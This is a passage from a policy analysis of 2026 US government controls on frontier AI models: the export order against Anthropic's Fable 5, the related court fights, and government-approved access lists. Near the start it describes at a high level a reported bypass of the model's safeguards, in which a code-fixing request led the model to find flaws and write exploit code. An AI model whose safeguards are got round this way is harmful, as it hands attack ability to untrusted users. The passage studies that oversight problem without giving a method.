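The government's version comes mostly from Sacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the safeguard or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, the administration issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

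Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 on the same task, and all three found the same flaws. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

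If those tests are right, the bypass gave China nothing that a Chinese model couldn't already provide, and the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. But the government may have worried more about the safeguard than about those particular flaws. Only the safeguards keep the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, and a gap in one place could mean gaps elsewhere. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said somebody would probably find one eventually, which makes the government's caution easier to understand.

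Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look trivial. The one outside check it cites is by researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards and, the company says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's specialists apparently thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order.

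Anthropic settled the matter by training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users got back a slightly worse product. In return, the filter protects against something that, on Anthropic's evidence, several other models would still do.

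### How export law reached a chatbot

The legal route had four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" includes information.
2. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.
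3. The department usually sets its controls in published regulations. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.
4. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department normally uses these letters to tell American makers of chips and chip-making equipment that they need a licence to supply particular customers in China who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. It has sent them fairly regularly. The letters stay private, and a public rule often follows.

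The June letter rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

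Both provisions existed before June, but the department stretched them. It had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration had written a rule covering model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Customers used Fable 5 without its weights leaving Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would hardly have affected the public. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguard.

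The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. It had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

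Rozenshtein sees one way round the difficulty. A model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained what an attacker needs to build or use a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign nationals from the model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

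Mayer Brown accepts that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities. But the regulation concerns named countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it, as the order does, to require a licence for every foreign person. Rozenshtein nevertheless calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and he judges the administration's earlier action against Anthropic less favourably.

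### Reasons, notice and appeal

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons when it acted, so Just Security had to infer the probable legal basis from press reports. Anthropic said its own copy gave no details of the security concern. The public had to rely on posts on X by Sacks and Lutnick.

Some secrecy was sensible, because attackers could use a published bypass. But the government could have said how serious a bypass has to be before it will recall a model. Without that threshold, other developers couldn't tell what would trigger a recall of their own models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay, predicts that companies facing unexplained orders will delay new releases. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it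 into an attack and how easily others could find it. A company under investigation shouldn't write the standard for judging itself, but any public scale would let outsiders argue about whether Amazon's discovery justified a recall.

A government can act quickly and still explain its decision publicly. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes. It published its reasons with the order, which applied to every American airline that flew the aircraft.

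The two accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had notice. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had an informal warning and turned down a chance to fix the problem. It had no formal warning. American courts don't always require a hearing before the government acts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a separate dispute, explains that judges weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would prevent it, and what the government needs. In an emergency the hearing can come later. But a short hearing beforehand might have been useful here. Running Amazon's requests through a few other models doesn't take long, and the results would have shown officials whether Fable 5 was adding any danger before they recalled it.

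Anthropic complied without suing, and the only challenge described in the legal commentary came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It said that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

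Suing would have been hard in any case. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary rules under which courts review federal agencies, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that officials broke the statute or the Constitution. A ruling might also have come too late. In its separate case in California, Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction, 17 days after it sued. At the same pace, a suit filed on Monday 15 June would have brought a first ruling on 2 July, after the department had lifted the order.

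### A test by passport

Export law always sorts people by nationality and usually distinguishes between foreign countries, but the June order put a British hospital, a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer in the same category. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former official in the administration that issued the order, who found it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home because of the order.

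Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, that criminal would have kept access, while foreign security staff who wanted to protect their own systems would have lost it. The order makes more sense if the only worry was foreign governments, but even then an intelligence service can presumably find an American willing to lend it an account.

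A longer order would also have reduced users' privacy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify which of their employees, contractors and automated systems could reach a controlled model, directly or through other software. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would have had to collect proof of nationality from all of them or keep the model switched off. Private control already reduces privacy, since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, but collecting identity documents would have reduced it considerably further.

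### The February quarrel and the suspicion of retaliation

The free-speech case against the June order, taken alone, is fairly weak. Officials stopped people from using a tool for writing and research, which affects speech, but they didn't target a particular opinion. An appeals court protected the publication of encryption code in 1999 but later withdrew its decision, so that case offers little guidance. A much more serious complaint is that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

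The California court's order sets out the history. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

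Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. The law Hegseth cited defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The War Department argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim, and Anthropic has no means of reaching a model once the military has installed it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

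On 27 August the court ruled that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the designation broke the statute. The memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrusting it. When the judge asked at the court hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

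Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job and that Hegseth had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

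| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the sanctions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Later ruling | For Anthropic on almost all claims, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, with one dissent |

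The statutes differ, but the judges also differed in how willing they were to second-guess officials. The California court compared the stated fear of sabotage with what the government was doing at the time and concluded that the fear was not genuine. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges in Washington suggested at the May hearing that an unpredictable technology and a distrusted vendor were reason enough. A company that loses access to a market for criticising the government can't be sure how closely a court will examine the government's reasons.

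Neither ruling concerns the export order, and the evidence that the order came from the same hostility towards Anthropic is mixed. Just Security noted that Commerce hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. But the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, and the government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. On 26 June OpenAI also announced that it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it kept its existing models available. Genuine alarm seems a fairly likely cause of the order. Hostility may explain why officials were so quick to believe the worst and chose such a blunt remedy, but nothing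 on record proves it.

That uncertainty does harm even if the order was made in good faith, because a lab that has been through the events of February and June has good reason not to criticise the government again. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the earlier sanctions signalled that companies must follow the government's wishes or face similar treatment. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute in October, argues more broadly that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, that this endangers constitutionally protected expression, and that limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

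### The defence of the order

The order can be defended using Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that a model of this class was too dangerous to release widely. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus on those warnings: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Anthropic then released such a model, relying on safeguards to make it safe. When a trusted partner reported a flaw in those safeguards, officials had to decide what to do without knowing how large the flaw was.

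An unnecessary recall costs money but, unlike an attack on a hospital or a power grid, can be undone. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8, which a fortnight earlier had been among the best models they could buy. Nobody went to prison or paid a fine, and the dispute ended in an agreement that gave the government earlier warning about future models. A slower procedure might have left the vulnerability open during a legal dispute.

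This is a decent case for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for anything longer. Officials could compare Fable 5 with other models early on, and after that the reason for keeping it from everyone would have depended on results that nobody outside could see. They could also have looked for a narrower measure, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to the older model while Anthropic worked on the filter. The final repair does much the same for suspicious requests.

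William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that the officials had no good option in June. Controlling too little, he says, lets adversaries acquire American technology, while controlling too much drives customers to foreign suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. He doubts that technical fixes solve the problem, since none is permanent, and thinks the better long-term answer is to innovate faster.

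### Central control, or control without a statute

The case shows that an American official can take a frontier model away from the entire world in an evening under existing laws, and that the legality of doing so can remain undecided months later. One case can't show how often governments would abuse such a power, or whether a more restrained administration would use it better.

Most commentators blamed the lack of a law written for such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations says the government resorted to "ad hoc legal contortions" because the country has no comprehensive AI statute. The Cato Institute argued that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass an AI governance framework. An executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, and the R Street Institute complained that the government imposed such licensing ten days later, with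 less process than its own voluntary scheme offered. Anthropic's Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided the law guarded against favouritism. Graylin and Rosenwasser also prefer domestic regulation, because they think export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

A good statute would deal with many of the faults. It could require published standards, apply them to every developer and allow access to users who pose no threat, whatever their nationality. Anthropic would then have known on 9 June what sort of bypass would cause it to lose the model.

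The February dispute is a reason not to expect too much from this. The statute Hegseth used already required him to consult other officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain the risk to Congress. The record doesn't describe any lesser measure that his department considered, and the government conceded procedural errors in court. The statute still mattered, because it gave the California judge specific requirements to enforce. But the announcement had already alarmed more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers, who asked what it meant for them, and the designation under the other law remained in place.

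Centralisation itself also causes part of the problem. The June order worked because every publicly used copy of Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic controlled or could have shut off. The same arrangement let the company repair the safeguard for all its users at once. A law can't separate the power to repair a model for everyone from the power to turn it off, because both depend on the same central control.

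Lawmakers could make it harder to keep a model suspended. They might let officials suspend a model immediately but have the suspension lapse after ten days unless the government published its grounds and persuaded a judge to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its evidence in court by 22 June or lift the suspension on Fable 5.

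## Case: government-approved access lists in 2026

Approved access lists were a more common form of control in 2026 than the June export order, which cut everyone off from a model at once. These lists let chosen organisations use a model earlier than the public, or with fewer safeguards. The labs drew up the first lists themselves in April, but by late June the Trump administration was approving OpenAI's customers.

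### The labs' own lists

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving its unreleased Mythos Preview model to organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 unnamed others. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

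OpenAI asked customers to apply for access, and the following week it released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to those who passed its vetting. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that federal agencies had to go through the same process as companies. OpenAI later launched Daybreak. Nolan's *OpenAI Just Shipped Daybreak. The Cyber Tier Is Now a Two-Horse Race* describes it as three tiers: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with vetted access, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

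Axios reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI were working with government agencies to decide who would have access. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that an organisation that wanted Mythos Preview had to persuade Anthropic, and that many spent the next two months trying.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the list, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 needed them, the list covered about one in a thousand.

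### Time to repair

The argument for these lists starts from the fact that the same skill can find flaws to repair or to exploit. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Flaws repaired before then are much less useful to an attacker who later gets a similar model.

One repair can also protect people who have no access to the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The maintainers' fix protected everyone who installed the update. The largest software makers' repairs reach the most people, which is a good reason to start with those companies. Including Apple and Microsoft on the first list therefore isn't in itself a sign of favouritism.

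The head start helps only if the flaws are fixed in time. Glasswing partners had found ten thousand serious flaws by June, but Anthropic didn't say how many had been fixed. A long backlog is itself dangerous, because anyone who stole the list of unfixed flaws could use it to pick targets.

The clearest count of repairs comes from a model that was already publicly available. CyberScoop reports that customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws weren't necessarily as serious as those Mythos found. But the figure suggests that defenders can do much of the repair work without a restricted model, and that a lab could limit the best model for finding flaws to a few users while giving everyone good tools for fixing them.

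OpenAI's figures show the same gap between finding flaws and fixing them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes more than 400 flaws that the company's model found in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could help an intruder gain wider control of a machine. OpenAI was still working with others to repair them, but Google had already fixed a serious flaw that the model found in the Chrome browser.

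In August Anthropic began giving more customers the results of its restricted model without direct access to it. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and would receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who can only receive patches has much less opportunity to do so. The company also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

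This is the narrow service that Howard predicted, and it seems to work fairly well for this purpose. A hospital that wants to repair its software needs the patches more than the weights. The service also weakens the case for short lists, since many more organisations can safely receive a patch than can safely receive the model.

The think tank Third Way wants a law that would require vetting models before release and give defenders of critical infrastructure first access. Any decision to block or release a model would be reversible and expire after a set time. An expiry date makes sense because the reason for excluding everyone else weakens as maintainers finish their repairs.

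### The government joins the selection

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
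2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer.

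The order rules out mandatory licensing. Like most executive orders, it also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government, so a company that officials left off a list couldn't use it to demand a place or an explanation. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

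The government was choosing customers before the procedure was complete. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. By 10 August it described the model as in production, with the ordinary safeguards for customers outside Daybreak, so the approved customers' head start lasted at most about six weeks.

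A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that the administration would let a small group use Mythos 5 again. More than a hundred companies and institutions received approval, many with ties to Glasswing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks but didn't explain what the risks were or what had changed. Organisations outside the group couldn't tell from the letter what they would have to do to get access.

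### Gold Eagle and the meaning of "voluntary"

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix software flaws with the help of private companies. It seems to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for. The order tells the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches, but gives it no role in deciding who may use a model.

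Sources in CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* described a much bigger role. One person said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. One source also said that future releases through Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each list of partners. A White House official replied in the same report that the government doesn't approve releases, that all testing and meetings were "voluntary", and that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of a release.

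For GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, the sources' account fits the record better than the official's. The two accounts overlap less than they seem to, because the official denied approving releases while the sources spoke of approving customers. But the scope of a release surely includes who can use the model, and OpenAI had said publicly in June that its customers needed the administration's approval.

OpenAI could formally have refused the limits, but it agreed to them two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its best model, and the June order didn't change the government's export powers. No published evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, but nobody would have needed to. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional with a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's views, calls the result a "de facto involuntary" licensing system.

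CNBC based its account of future rules on a few anonymous sources, and the record since then is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its next big model, GPT-6 Astra, to the government for review before releasing it in September. But OpenAI described the first users as people it had selected, and said it would widen access once it was confident in the model. Officials may have approved those users too, but neither side announced any such approval.

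### A framework that few people had read

On 1 August, officials finished the framework for reviewing models. Three days later, the White House went through it with staff from large technology companies, but didn't publish the text. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models.

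On 8 September, Semafor reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had written to the White House asking it to publish its framework for testing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs, because they can prepare for the review while everyone else has to guess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the text was still unpublished that month.

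A small company that keeps its weights private has the strongest complaint. If it is training a model that might cross the classified threshold, it doesn't know whether it will face a review. It can ask the government, but only if it already knows whom to ask and what the answer will involve. A large lab that has read the framework can plan for a month's delay, hire staff to deal with the testers and tell its investors what to expect.

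The exemption weakens the complaint for open-weight developers. If the reports are right, these developers avoid the review altogether, and the burden falls on the labs that the coalition thinks secrecy protects. However, a company can't safely rely on an exemption it knows about only from anonymous sources, especially when officials could drop it without telling anyone.

The exemption also gives the developer of a dangerous model a reason to publish the weights, since doing so could avoid the review, even though a hosted model is easier to monitor and withdraw. This matters little while open models are clearly weaker than the best private ones, as Dahlkamp and his colleagues reported they were in August. If an open model reached the threshold, officials would have to drop the exemption or leave unchecked the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

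### From a secret list to published tiers

By September, companies badly wanted to join the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives members early access to the most advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, but mainly reports confusion about the programme outside the administration.

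OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages that month. The first users with full access to its cyber abilities were the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name, according to Fortune (2026). Members of Daybreak came next. Paying customers would follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, though without the strongest cyber abilities. Besides safety, OpenAI told Fortune that it needed time to add computing capacity for such a large model, so early users would probably have had some head start even without any concern about hackers.

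Anthropic moved furthest towards open rules. On 6 October it replaced its invitation list with three tiers that organisations can apply to join, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains what each requires:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software.
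- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with the owner's permission.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing the most sensitive systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for this tier together with the US government.

The company also published its reasons for refusing applicants. It considers whether it can confirm their identity, how well they protect their accounts, and whether somebody could force them to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police.

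These rules were still in force in early December, with some changes. Anthropic aimed to answer applicants for the lowest tier within two days and those for the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand was delaying answers for the middle tier. Successful applicants could use Mythos 5.2, released in November. A refused applicant could try again after seven days. The December version of the *Cyber Verification Program* allowed Anthropic to withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it saw activity that broke its policies. The government's influence was clearest in the top tier, where a testing firm still needed to satisfy both Anthropic and the officials.

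### Who got in, and how far ahead they were

Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SecurityWeek identified nine of them from their own membership announcements.

| Sector | Known members of Glasswing or Daybreak | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, cloud services and chips | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Among the world's largest companies, or part of one |
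| Networks and security products | Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos, Tenable, TrendAI, Netskope, BeyondTrust, Rubrik | Mostly large or mid-sized companies |
| Finance | JPMorganChase, Intercontinental Exchange | Very large |
| Telecoms and industry | BT, Hitachi | Very large |
| Open-source software | Linux Foundation | Non-profit |
| Security testing | Trail of Bits, SpecterOps (both Daybreak) | Small specialist firms |

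The table names 20 of about 200 Glasswing members, so it can't show how large the typical member was. Companies that sell security products had a commercial reason to announce their membership, while a water company had good reason not to. Still, the launch partners got the model first, and all but the Linux Foundation are big businesses.

| Restricted model | Who chose the users | Head start over the public | Published criteria |
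|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic, in contact with officials | 63 days until Fable 5, and 182 days until general applications opened for Mythos models | Organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Administration approved OpenAI's customers | At most 45 days | None in the announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI, after government review | Days for the general model, longer for its full cyber abilities | A broad description of the groups |
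| White House trusted-partner list, September | The administration | Depends on the model | Unclear to outsiders |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Anthropic, with officials for the top tier | None for the underlying model, which the public has as Fable 5.2 | Detailed requirements for each tier |

The third column mixes two different advantages. One is early access to a more capable model, which lasted from a few days to about two months. The other is permission to use a model for security work that its safeguards would normally block, which lasted much longer. For example, a security company with only Fable 5 had its requests about attacks sent to the weaker Opus 4.8.

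The second advantage hardly matters to people in other fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted model scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research and the public one 74.6. The advantage matters a great deal, though, to people whose job is to attack systems with permission. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced cyber requests, such as breaking through a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary customers and 2 per cent for members of the lower Daybreak tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the higher tier could use, completed 95 per cent. Yet it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in a software project and writing a useful report on them, so it may give its users no advantage in some defensive work.

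### Labs and their large customers

Critics who say that the lists entrench incumbents may mean the labs or the labs' customers, and the evidence is stronger for the customers.

Selective access did benefit the labs by letting them sell a model they considered too dangerous for general release, which Axios called the best of both worlds. Partners who built their security work around Mythos during the free period would have found it hard to switch. And when Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanning tool, it began competing with security companies that couldn't get the model. It invited such companies to build Mythos into their products, but each product needs Anthropic's approval, and in December it still wasn't accepting any that let customers give the model their own instructions.

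But the government's lists also cost the labs money. OpenAI couldn't sell GPT-5.6 Sol to most of its customers for several weeks, and it objected publicly. If the reports about the framework are accurate, the review applied only to the leading developers. Scarcity didn't keep prices high either. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April, $10 for Mythos 5 in June and $8 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Cheaper computing may explain part of the fall, but a company with a secure monopoly would have had little reason to pass the savings on. A claim that the lists entrenched the leading labs would need evidence that a new developer gave up because of them, and none of this shows that.

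The customers on the lists had a clearer advantage over their own rivals. In April, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the biggest security companies, had a model that could find flaws human reviewers had missed for decades. A start-up competing with them might have had to wait until October to apply for it. In six months a company can learn how to use such a model, train its staff and advertise the results. Axios suggested watching whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match. Nobody has yet published figures on sales or market share, so there is evidence only that these companies had the opportunity.

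The October rules reduced this advantage without removing it. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers had to go through a joint review with the government, with no target date. An established testing firm can qualify for the middle tier by showing a recognised accreditation or membership of an international security forum. A smaller firm can qualify with a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a reference or report from recent work. These requirements are modest for a real business and much lighter than a frontier developer's compliance costs would be.

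Money is also an obstacle for public bodies. Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments pay for cyber defence, and California and Texas were the first to join, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. This helps the kind of user mentioned in the June order but rarely found among the lists' named members.

### Outside researchers and allied countries

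The new tiers offered less to people who study the models than to people who defend networks. A university can apply to Anthropic's programme, but it exists for security work, and no tier's purposes include research into how the model behaves. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritise safety testers when it next expanded Glasswing. No university or academic group is among the members named so far.

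Outside experts are best placed to tell whether the restrictions in the government's lists make sense. During the dispute over Fable 5, the public had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that independent evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A classified threshold instead limits outside scrutiny, because only people with clearance can check whether officials have set it sensibly.

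In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, an allied government's body for testing frontier models, until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the reason given was "because they're American companies". Unless the labs postpone their releases, British testers will have less time to find problems before the public gets the models.

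Access for foreign companies widened and then narrowed within a month. Before June, Mythos Preview had gone mainly to organisations in the United States and Britain, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, partly in response to requests from around the world. The export order followed ten days later. When the administration relented, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for not having a strong AI industry of its own.

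A country outside the lists still benefits from some of the repairs. When Microsoft fixes Windows, hospitals in Lyon and Ohio get the same update. But software that a French ministry wrote for itself stays unchecked unless someone in France can use a comparable model. The defenders-first argument therefore supports giving allies access, at least to scan their own systems. The best argument against this is that a model is harder to keep from an adversary when more organisations can use it. Anthropic's concern that someone could compel access is a version of that argument, and it can justify refusing an organisation in a particular country, but not treating every foreign organisation alike. By October Anthropic was again working with the US government to admit more members abroad.

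China controls its models differently. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep politically forbidden material out of the AI's answers. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules restrict what Chinese users can read far more than American lists do, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights that anyone abroad can download.

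Allies and attackers that can't get the best American model can turn to a Chinese one. On 17 July, three weeks after the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had defended the export order in June, then warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it restricted its own companies with rules other countries ignored.

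## Records of lobbying and rule-making

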